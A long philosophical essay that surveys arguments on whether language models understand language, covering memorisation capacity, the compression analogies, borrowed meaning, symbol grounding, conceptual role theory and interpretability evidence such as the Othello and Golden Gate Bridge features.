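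These warnings could be right even if models understood a great deal. A model might understand every verdict in the archives and still repeat their prejudices, and a judge would have good reason not to let it decide sentences. The claim that a model can reflect only the past also doesn't show that it lacks understanding. EQUATION, the falling-object program, may have got its formula from old measurements, but it is right about falls that haven't happened yet. The warning is stronger for values, because a court can't learn what it ought to decide from a formula fitted to old verdicts.

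One of Vallor's arguments belongs to both debates. Hudson (2025) reports in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror* that she borrows the phrase "space of reasons" from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who meant by it the practice of justifying what one says. She argues that since nobody can follow how a model reached its output, we can't reason with it, and officials can hide behind it. Hudson replies that justifying what one says sounds like something language models can do. He also mentions ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that made users feel heard and understood, and asks what more anyone could require. ELIZA is a poor example because feeling understood is an impression in the user. His first point is stronger, but Vallor told Nautilus that a model invents its account of its reasoning afterwards, and that the account collapses under questioning. Researchers can test that claim, at least in part, by comparing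 a model's stated reasons with its internal activity.

### A machine full of answers

Vallor's comparison of a language model to a mirror doesn't account for storage. A mirror shows only what is in front of it, but a language model can answer questions about Shakespeare long after its developers have disconnected it from the training text, so it must have stored something. Vallor could use a photograph instead, which stores an image and, like a reflection, isn't a body, but photographs don't answer questions. Her view needs a device that stores human work and can also answer questions.

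In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described a machine whose replies all come from its programmers. They list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. To give the replies a personality, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it picks again from the conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine could chat sensibly for an hour, but Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster", and any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

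Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, not only on whether they are sensible. (*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it isn't intelligent.) But Block thought that a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, not just its programmers', just as people do however much their parents contributed.

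Nobody could build the look-up machine. Block's rough estimate allows 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains perhaps 100 sentences, so the number of conversations is:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. A language model might still be a smaller version of this machine that stores what people have actually written and retrieves the closest match. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* proposes treating this as the null hypothesis, the explanation that evidence has to rule out.

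### How much a model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much fits. They trained small language models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, because 2¹¹ is 2,048, so each sequence carries 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, and a model can predict them only by remembering them. As the researchers added sequences, the total that a model remembered rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights.)

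Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At their rate, its capacity is:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

That leaves the model one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens. They estimate the text at about 7 terabytes, which seems low for so many tokens but is still more than 1,900 times what the model can hold. Even compressed tenfold, the text would be nearly 200 times too large. A model with a trillion parameters could hold 450 gigabytes, so the argument is weaker for very large models unless their training sets have grown too.

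Other estimates of the rate vary with what the models were trained to store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found 2 bits per parameter for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 for random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 for factual knowledge. Lower rates strengthen the case against look-up. But the random-token models had at most 20 million parameters, so applying their rate to 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation.

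A model of that size almost certainly doesn't contain all of its training text. But *Physics of Language Models* estimates that 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain, so a model that works something like a lookup table could answer a great many factual questions. Because the limit is on the total amount stored, a model can also keep a famous speech word for word by keeping less of everything else.

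### What compression does to text

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared ChatGPT to a compressed photograph. He begins with a German construction company that copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine in 2013. The rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. To save space, the copier had stored a single image for several patches that looked alike. This is lossy compression, which restores only an approximation of the original. The errors were hard to notice because the wrong numbers looked sharp.

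Chiang thinks chatbots make things up for the same reason. The model has discarded most of the web and fills the gaps with something plausible. He adds that the loss makes a model look clever. A program that quoted web pages exactly would seem like a slightly better search engine, while one that paraphrases sounds like a student who has understood the reading.

But compression can also support the opposite conclusion, as Chiang recognises. A file might contain a million sums, each adding two five-digit numbers. Each answer takes up to 18 bits, so a plain list of answers needs about 18 million bits. A short program that adds and carries might need only a few thousand, and it would also correctly answer sums that aren't in the file.

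Next-token training rewards this kind of compression. Measured in base-2 logarithms, the loss on a token is the number of bits a good coding scheme needs to record it, given the model's prediction. A network that could add would predict the digits after "245 + 821 =" with near certainty, so recording them would take almost no bits.

Morris and colleagues saw something like this pressure when they moved from random tokens to real text. While the training set was small, the models memorised particular passages. Once it exceeded their capacity, they stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting text outside the training set. One explanation is that a model at capacity has to share information between examples. Pham's diffusion models similarly went from copying pictures to producing new ones as their training sets grew.

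Morris and colleagues also gave the models the beginnings of passages and checked whether the models reproduced the rest exactly. With the largest training sets, the models succeeded about as often on passages they had never seen as on passages from their training. So a model can complete a passage exactly without having memorized it. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, so the result may not apply to texts that appear on thousands of web pages.

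A program can compress text by using what passages have in common, without finding the rules that explain them. The zip format shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 300 megabytes by exploiting repeated strings of letters, with no knowledge of physics or history. A model can save bits by learning Newton's laws, but also by learning that "supply is low" often occurs near "prices rise". A lossy compressor can also discard whatever takes too many bits to keep. If five-digit sums are rare in the training text, getting them wrong adds very little to the loss.

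GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, seems not to have worked out how to add. According to Chiang, it nearly always added two-digit numbers correctly but was right only 10% of the time with five-digit numbers, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. It hadn't just memorised its correct sums either, since most of them were nowhere on the web.

This example is out of date. Current models add five-digit numbers easily, and developers now reward reasoning models for correct answers in mathematics. Chiang wrote that his JPEG comparison would no longer apply once models produced text good enough to train new models, since a JPEG only gets worse each time someone resaves it. Models get better when they train on their own answers after a program has checked them. The program supplies information that wasn't in the original text, so the models don't improve by themselves, but they are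 no longer just blurry copies of the web.

*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a blog post that answers Chiang, prefers a comparison with orange juice. A JPEG tries to restore one particular picture, while a chatbot that writes an encyclopedia article has no particular article to restore. Many different articles would do. Suppose that a program p describes a set of m suitable articles, and that the real article, x, is a typical member. Then:

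length of p + log₂ m ≈ length of the shortest description of x

With 1,024 articles in the set, picking out x takes 10 bits. An ideal generator would keep p, discard those 10 bits, and choose new ones at random for each article it produces. Each new article would then be another member of the set rather than a damaged copy of x. This leaves open whether p includes an understanding of the subject or only a very accurate description of what articles on the subject look like.

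### Borrowed meaning

A critic could accept all this and still say that the meaning of the new text is borrowed. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) works out this position in detail. It builds on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology that passes on what people know, like a library or a printing press.

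When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because of the biographer's beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald call this basic reference. On a photocopy of the page, the word refers to him only derivatively, through a chain of causes that leads back to the biographer. This is true even if nobody meant to copy the page.

A photocopier can't print new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that swaps names. From "Shakespeare was born in 1564" it might make "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful. The name gets its meaning from wherever the program found it, and the sentence keeps the structure of the original. A program that printed words at random might also produce the Shakespeare sentence, but only by a fluke, like wind blowing sand into the shape of letters. Lederman and Mahowald think language models resemble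 the name-swapping program, because their output makes sense only because their training text did. Models trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for this account. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, evidently Robespierre. Presumably nobody in the training text had called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have gotten its reference from there. The problem would be more serious if a model drew a new picture out of keyboard characters, named its parts and then discussed them by name. Lederman and Mahowald expected that models could do this, but left systematic tests to others.

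They look for someone else whose intentions could give the name its reference:

- **The people who rated the model's answers.** Lederman and Mahowald suspect that models without such training could do the task well enough too.
- **The developers.** A thermometer's maker gives meaning to readings that nobody foresaw. But it would be odd if the same model produced meaningful text when one team built it as a chatbot, and meaningless text when another team built it to score sentences.
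- **The user.** A random process might happen to produce the same prompt, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but a reader can also make sense of letters in the sand.

The remaining candidate is the model. The hypothesis that it intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre explains its answer simply and predicts what it will say about Marion next. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Anyone who finds this view at all plausible should therefore treat the example as some evidence that models have intentions. Block's machine is a reason for caution, because beliefs and intentions would explain its conversation very well too. Lederman and Mahowald also allow that models might have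 intentions but no understanding. Still, the example is hard to fit with the library view, since a library doesn't make up a name for Robespierre and then keep track of it.

### Inherited structure

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) makes a similar charge about grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. The paper diagrams two routes from a person with a question to statements about the world. On one, people can consult and interpret texts, and they also have direct experience. On the other, a person writes a prompt and interprets the model's output, and the diagram has no arrow from the model to the world.

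People who write about snow have usually seen and felt it, and others can ask them to justify what they say. Their sentences therefore fall into patterns that match the world, and a model can pick up those patterns. But Floridi and colleagues argue that "inheritance is not possession". The model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that Paris is the capital. Floridi and colleagues extend this argument to pictures, because a photograph is also a representation that people made. Bender and Koller had exempted systems that learn from photographs as well as text, but on this argument an image generator is no more grounded than a language model.

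The diagram states this position clearly but doesn't prove it, since its designers chose where to draw the arrows. Their definition of success has a similar limitation. For a person in situation h, the output is sound if:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Under this definition, any statement a person reads in the output counts as a hallucination if an ideal reader could not have drawn it from reliable human sources, even if it is true. A customer-service chatbot that correctly explains some Python code counts as hallucinating, because the company's documents don't cover programming. The definition treats such additions as errors, so it can't show that a model never contributes anything of its own.

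### People who learned from books

Nobody alive has met Shakespeare, and most people who know about the Roman Senate have only read about it. If understanding can't come from other people's words, they don't understand these subjects either. Floridi and colleagues reject that conclusion, allowing that someone can be connected to Paris through reliable documents or by belonging to a community of people who know about it. But a model learns from the same documents, and getting understanding from others doesn't prevent a learner from having it. Floridi and colleagues therefore need to explain why the documents connect a reader to Paris but leave the model with only borrowed patterns.

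Floridi and colleagues answer that human readers don't start with text. Someone who has never been to Paris has walked down streets, crossed rivers and lived under a government, so they can connect the words in a guidebook to the city with their own experience. They cite the philosopher Guy Dove, who argues that people learn part of what words mean from language alone, but that this ability depends on a foundation in bodily experience. Readers can also ask questions, and others hold them responsible for what they claim to know. Vallor made a related point about GPT-3 in Noema's *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*. She wrote that, besides lacking sentience and self-awareness, GPT-3 did none of the labour of understanding, which people carry on throughout their lives.

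This is a good answer for Paris, but it changes the argument. The model's deficiency is now that it has no concepts from its own experience to attach the borrowed ones to, rather than the borrowing itself, which the reader does too. How much this matters should depend on the subject. Having held things must help a great deal with understanding the word "grasp", and having lived in a town helps with Paris. It is harder to see how bodily experience helps with the theory of prime numbers, beyond some early counting on one's fingers. Floridi and colleagues don't allow for such differences, because they hold that a model has no grounding in any subject. Their appeal to the reader's experience supports a weaker conclusion, that models miss more in some subjects than in others.

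## The case that models understand, fully or in part

A model that makes more errors in some subjects than in others may still understand a good deal about the subjects where it makes the fewest. Some writers go further and argue that models understand much as people do. Their arguments draw on the demands of predicting text, the nature of concepts, ordinary conversations with chatbots, and the structures that researchers find inside trained networks. One of these arguments could succeed even if all the others failed.

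### What very good prediction takes

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, accepts that language models are a kind of autocomplete but thinks critics haven't considered what very good autocomplete requires. In remarks quoted in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, he argues that to predict the next word really well, "you have to understand what's being said". On this view, training a model to predict well forces it to understand.

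Older autocomplete software counted phrases. It suggested "chips" after "fish and" because "chips" had often come next. A language model works differently, as Hinton explains in R&D World. It converts words into features, which are properties the network has learned to detect, and these features interact to predict the next word. For example, the vector for "bat" loses its animal features near "baseball". According to Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of one of his talks, Hinton compares words to Lego blocks that have thousands of dimensions and change shape to fit their context. According to the same summary, he also claims that models store no strings of words at all, which is too strong because models can recite some passages word for word.

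Irony shows why good prediction might take more than counting. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that when a text is ironic, "a lot of things flip", and that recognising this helps predict words. Suppose a review reads "Wonderful airline. They have now lost my bags twice. I will", and the next word is "never". A network that detects the irony will probably give "never" a higher probability than one that doesn't, and training strengthens whatever produced the better prediction.

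The airline example doesn't prove Hinton's claim that understanding is the only way to predict well. A network could also favour "never" because the word often follows complaints about lost bags. This shortcut would reduce the loss on the sentence about as much as understanding it would, so training would not favour either. Hinton can reply that each shortcut covers too few cases. The network would need another one for ironic praise of a restaurant and another for a film, whereas a single feature for irony would use less of its limited capacity. This is a good reason to expect some such features to form, but it supports only the weaker claim that understanding is often the most efficient way to predict well. The training objective alone doesn't show how often a particular model relies on understanding rather than shortcuts.

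In the post on Gelman's blog, the writer admits to doing a lot of "glorified autocomplete" at work too, for example in research meetings. If people can produce suitable replies automatically, a suitable reply is weak evidence of thought. But an expert's automatic replies draw on years of earlier thinking, so the example doesn't show that something without understanding could reply as well.

### Meaning as a role

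*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) questions an assumption behind the story of the octopus on the cable, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" means something, but nobody can point to it. A perpetual motion machine can't exist, yet people understand the phrase. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, and people used both names before anyone knew that.

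Even a word for an ordinary object can apply to things that nobody has imagined yet. Piantadosi and Hill ask readers to think of postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, and stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent. These have no look or material in common. They are all stamps, roughly, because someone pays for one and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

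The theory also fits the way most people understand physics. The equation f = m × a relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. Most people can't say what mass ultimately is, but they still mean something when they use the equation.

If concepts get their meaning this way, text contains a lot of information about meaning, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity by measuring the moon's movements, which gravity shaped. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often leaves exactly the right space for a zinc ion, although its training data never included one.

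But working backwards doesn't always lead to the right theory. For centuries, astronomers predicted the moon's position fairly well by imagining circles that moved on other circles, with no idea of gravity. A language model might similarly find some other system that predicts text well. Piantadosi and Hill agree that the question is empirical. They say researchers can't settle it from a model's design, training data or objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. They think the results so far partly favour models.

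Part of the evidence that models understand is that they arrange words much as people do when judging which words are similar. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out that conceptual role theory traditionally requires more than this, including sensitivity to what follows from what. "Hot" and "cold" are similar in that they appear in the same sorts of sentences, but opposite things follow from them. A network that only placed the two words close together would miss most of their role, and it would capture more of it if it could reliably work out that you shouldn't touch a hot pan but can touch a cold one.

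*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the further objection that even theories that locate meaning in inference require some inferences to begin or end outside language. For example, someone sees an animal and says "this is a cat", or hears "the cat wants to come in" and opens the door. A system that handles only text makes neither kind of inference.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference is one part of a concept's role and matters for some concepts but not others. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but people once didn't know that water was H₂O, and the word "water" still meant something to them. Learning water's chemistry enriched a concept they already had. Similarly, adding a camera to a language model might enrich concepts it already has.

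This argument is persuasive for any single word, but someone who has only read about coconuts has at least seen other fruit. The octopus has no such contact for any word, and the history of "water" is not an example of that.

### What people notice in conversation

Piantadosi and Hill would look inside a model for understanding, but the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that talking to it is enough. They start from the everyday observation that when people ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells them. They add that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They also hold that answering a question is an action, that actions come with intentions, and that anything with intentions has goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full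 linguistic and cognitive agent, "on par with humans".

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) observes that writers on both sides usually argue about one mental capacity at a time. It names Cappelen and Dever as an exception. They defend several capacities at once but leave out consciousness, which they consider too hard and perhaps not a single thing.

Cappelen and Dever think we should check whether models understand before working out what understanding is, the reverse of the order many philosophers would follow. Biologists could find frogs long before anyone had a theory of what makes something a frog. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to chat with her, without waiting for linguists to agree on a theory of grammar.

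They treat good conversation as strong evidence of understanding, not as its definition, so Block's look-up machine is not a counterexample to their argument. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, the mere possibility that he is innocent gives us no reason to doubt his guilt. Likewise, the possibility of a mindless machine that talks well gives us no reason to think that ChatGPT is one.

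How much weight to give people's impression that a model has a mind depends on how good people are at recognising minds. Cappelen and Dever would put the success rate well over 99%, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker. They answer the apparent counterexample of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, with the case of a company vice-president who chatted with it without knowing it was a program and replied "this is ridiculous" after only four sentences from it. People have had far longer conversations with current models and still come away with the impression of a mind.

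Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, doubt that this difference helps. They note that models can become less accurate over long conversations, and that even a consistent model might only produce a stronger version of the same illusion. They call the illusion "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

People's success rate at recognising minds is also a problem, because it comes from telling other people and dogs from trees and refrigerators, none of which learned to talk from a vast collection of human writing. Cappelen and Dever recognise that a detector that relies on some sign of a mind will fail wherever the sign appears without one. They answer that people readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies, so the detector can't depend on a familiar body. But it could still depend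 on familiar language, which models learn to reproduce in training.

Suppose, though, that we find Jones with the knife on a film set. This doesn't show that he is innocent, but it explains why the scene might look like this even if he were. Training on human text is a similar reason for doubt, because it might produce humanlike answers with or without understanding. Cappelen and Dever insist that a sceptic must name something that models lack and show that minds require it. That is a fair demand to make of someone who claims that models don't understand, but not of someone who only thinks the evidence is weaker than it looks. To restore the evidence, Cappelen and Dever would need to show that training couldn't produce answers this good without understanding, as Hinton argues.

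The links from answering to action, intention, goals and reasoning are also open to question. If each of these four steps were 90% reliable for machines, and the steps were independent, the chance of all four holding would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Cappelen and Dever would deny that the steps are independent, since they think evidence for each capacity supports the others. They also ask how else anyone could explain a long run of correct answers. If Claude keeps naming the right capitals but doesn't know them, its success looks like a fluke. But EQUATION, the falling-object program, gives correct answers too, and we can explain them by its formula, without referring to beliefs. A good explanation of a model's answers might not need beliefs either, or it might include something that deserves to be called a belief.

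*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) makes the related argument that, because people know a good deal about how ChatGPT works, anyone who says it has communicative intentions should be able to say what in the system those could be. Cappelen and Dever don't do this, though they can fairly reply that people knew about one another's intentions long before neuroscience existed. That reply is weaker for a new kind of system, because the doubt is whether familiar methods apply to it.

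### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) try to identify what in the system could count as understanding. They start from the idea, shared by many philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of connection. For example, a model that reads about times of day could reach one tier without reaching the next.

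- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. "15:00", "3 p.m." and "three in the afternoon" look quite different. A model has something like the concept if a single internal feature responds to all of these, doesn't respond in the same way to other times, and affects what the model writes.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, and keeps the facts up to date. If a story begins at nine in the morning and the heroine waits five hours for a train, the model has to register that it is now two o'clock, and change this again when the train takes an hour.
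- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. There are 144 ways to add one hour to another on a 12-hour clock, and a model could memorise them all. It has the principle if it has replaced that table with a procedure that works for any pair, such as adding the numbers and subtracting 12 when the total is too large.

Beckmann and Queloz offer evidence for each tier of understanding. For the first, they cite a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge. The evidence for the second tier is a small network that was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and learned to track the state of the board. The evidence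 for the third is a network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where there are 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised the examples and later computed the answers by a procedure equivalent to turning a dial.

A sceptic might object that finding information in a network does not show understanding. A suitable classifier could find jet streams in a climate model's calculations, but nobody thinks that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the Othello network stores the board in a simple format, that the format seems to mirror the layout of the squares, and that changing the stored board changes the network's moves as predicted.

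The last of these answers is the most important, but it isn't sufficient, because changing the winds in a climate model would also change its forecast. Beckmann and Queloz give a better reply elsewhere in the paper, in their discussion of what makes a concept capable of error. Training keeps a feature because the feature helps with prediction, and some philosophers hold that this kind of selection gives the feature a function, as evolution gave hearts the function of pumping blood. A feature with the function of registering the Golden Gate Bridge is in error if it responds to the model's own body, or lack of one. On this view, a jet stream in a climate model can't be in error, because nothing selected it to stand for something else. Anyone who rejects that theory of function will find the reply less convincing.

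The strongest reason for caution comes from Beckmann and Queloz themselves, who describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side. Some apply principles, while others reproduce memorised text or exploit superficial cues. For example, researchers found a part of a model that handled the logical form of arguments correctly, but other parts could outweigh it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples when they were described as "vegetations" than when they were described as edible fruits. So an observer often can't tell which mechanism produced a correct answer.

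People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a shortcut, override it, and look for a few principles that cover many cases. This contrast may be less sharp for reasoning models, which can correct themselves. Because a model can combine understanding with shortcuts, "Do language models understand?" is a poor question. The same model might understand addition on a clock, have memorized the capital of Spain, and judge an argument about apples correctly for the wrong reason.

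### Knowing how to do the task

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in 2023 that there may be several kinds of understanding, so a model could lack the human kind and have another. This would allow for machines that are excellent at some things and strangely bad at others. But a defender of this view needs to specify what the other kind of understanding is. Otherwise, they could respond to every failure by saying that the model understands in its own way.

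Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, fill it in for the closely related case of knowledge. They distinguish two kinds:

- **Worldly knowledge** comes from a mental model of things in the world and how they affect one another.
- **Instrumental knowledge** is the ability to perform tasks successfully across a range of subjects.

On one account, a language model acquires instrumental knowledge because predicting the next word often depends on working out what task the text sets. For example, the text after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") is usually a summary.

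To illustrate the difference, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 in 2023 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. GPT-4 correctly chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they changed "ball" to "sphere" and "box" to "cube", it wrongly chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. Someone who imagines the objects will give the same answer both times, because the physics is the same. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 was comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works well for common wordings and badly for rare ones.

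One question put to one model, now long out of date, is weak evidence. The method is still good, because it changes the wording but not the facts. Yildirim and Paul think that compressing text could lead a network to recover some of the processes the text describes, and they cite the Othello network as a sign that this is possible. But they give three reasons for doubt. The Othello network was trained on more than a million examples for a board of only 64 squares. Each square had its own token, whereas ordinary writing doesn't divide the world so neatly. And a detailed model of the world might take too much computation when a rough one is good enough for most tasks. They expect models to acquire mostly instrumental knowledge, with some partial worldly knowledge.

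Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject even this modest claim. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. They think the same is true of a language model, which performs our tasks and has none of its own, and whose answers are true or relevant only by our standards.

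Something can perform someone else's task and still have knowledge. A guide dog works for its owner, and it may well know the way home. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the dog also has purposes of its own, such as getting fed. The dog does differ in this way from a map, and probably from a language model. But the argument then depends on the claim that only a creature with its own purposes can know anything. The examples of the map and the abacus don't establish that claim, because those tools also can't respond to a new question.

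Goddu and colleagues also argue that no amount of prediction can teach a system what it is for one thing to *make* another happen. If coloured light appeared on your wall in a fixed order of green, yellow, red, then green again, you could soon predict the next colour and still have no idea that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. People learn about causation, they say, by acting and by watching others act.

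This point is strong for someone who sees only the lights, but text also includes reports from people who went outside and looked, covered the lamp, or lived through a power cut. A model that learned from such reports might correctly predict what would happen to the colours if someone cut the cable. Goddu and colleagues could reply that reading about an action is different from performing one. But people learn from books that the moon causes tides, even though nobody has moved the moon to check. Perhaps readers can do this only because of earlier experience, as with the guidebook to Paris. Even then, the objection applies less clearly to recent systems that run code and use the results to change their approach, unless one agrees with Goddu and colleagues that these systems don't do anything at all.

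In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether models represent the world and whether they act in it. They test models against several theories of representation, which require, for example, that internal states carry information, affect behaviour and mirror the structure of what they stand for. They find quite strong evidence that models meet these conditions. To have beliefs and desires, a system must also be disposed to act in stable ways that serve its goals. The behaviour of models in games suggests such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider this evidence decisive.

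Part of the dispute over instrumental knowledge is about terminology. Psychologists use "instrumental" for what animals learn from the results of their own actions, and Goddu and colleagues object that Yildirim and Paul use it to mean something else. Yildirim and Paul could meet this objection by choosing another term, without changing their claim.

### How much of the dispute is about words

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey, about half of the natural language processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The field was divided, but the survey doesn't show why. The question was about what such a model could do in principle, and respondents decided for themselves what "understand" and "non-trivial" meant, so two researchers who expected the same of machines could have given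 opposite answers. The survey also predates reasoning models, so opinion may have changed since.

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) argue that much of the disagreement about whether models understand comes from different definitions, above all from different views about consciousness. They imagine a chatbot called Z that does extremely well on every possible test but seems to have no experience of anything. Someone who equates understanding with ability will say that Z understands, while someone who thinks understanding has to feel like something will say that it doesn't, and the two can still agree about everything Z does and everything that happens inside it. They propose that researchers use two separate definitions and say which one they mean.

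A better definition would end some of the arguments but not others. When Vallor says that thinking is a set of experiences, and Cappelen and Dever say that ChatGPT thinks but set consciousness aside, they may not be contradicting each other. But Hinton expects a model to predict "never" after the lost bags because it has registered the irony, while a sceptic expects it to rely on phrases about luggage. Even if they stopped using the word "understand", one of them would still be wrong about the network. A definition also wouldn't settle whether a model has one rule for adding hours or a table of sums, or whether learning from text can teach a system what would happen if someone covered the lamp.

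The choice of definition can also affect how far people trust a model. People tend to trust someone who understands a subject to answer new questions about it, so calling a model's ability "understanding" encourages them to trust the model in the same way. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the mixture of mechanisms makes that trust unsafe, even when a model contains the right principle. Someone who accepts their evidence might keep the word and add a warning, or drop the word because they expect people to ignore the warning.

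Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that models differ so much from familiar minds that our existing concepts neither apply to them nor fail to apply. In that case, even if researchers found out exactly how a model connects stamps with letters and payment, and how it would handle a stamp made of glass, the question of whether it understands "stamp" would still have no yes-or-no answer.

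## Whether text alone can connect words to things

Before asking whether a language model understands the word "stamp", one can ask whether the word refers to stamps at all when the model writes it. A language model's training data contains only text, not the things the text describes. Stevan Harnad gave this difficulty its usual name, the symbol grounding problem, in 1990.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

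Bender and Koller borrowed from Harnad the example of a Chinese dictionary, which is useless to a learner who knows no language. People can use a dictionary because they already know what some of its words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad aimed his argument at the AI of his time, which handled symbols by explicit rules. He wanted to link the symbols to stored traces of how objects look to a sensor, and to the features that distinguish categories.

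Harnad doesn't think that every word needs such a link. In Skywritings' *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog, he says that a learner who can connect enough words to things directly can get the rest from definitions. One can write the process as a rule:

G₀ = the words that the learner can already connect to things

Gₙ₊₁ = Gₙ, plus every word whose definition uses only words in Gₙ

Suppose the learner can recognise horses and stripes, and the dictionary defines a zebra as a horse with stripes. If we ignore little words such as "with", "zebra" joins G₁. Harnad reports that about 1,000 well-chosen words in G₀ are enough to reach the whole dictionary. But if G₀ is empty, G₁ and every later set are empty too, however large the dictionary is. Harnad thinks a text-only model is in this position.

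The rule assumes that the learner has to make the first connections. Some philosophers think that other people have already made them.

### Names with a history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two cases, based on an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the first, ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano.

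Now suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained this mistake. His only real belief about Peano fits Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke would be talking about Gödel, and his text would be true. The philosopher Saul Kripke used cases like this to argue that what a name refers to depends on its history. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and other people pick it up from them. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Cappelen and Dever, stresses that on this view, what a word is about doesn't depend on how a mind or a neural network processes it.

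Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds of things. On his imaginary Twin Earth, the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. Experts can also settle what a word refers to. If someone who can't tell an elm from a beech points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the word still refers to beeches, so the statement is false.

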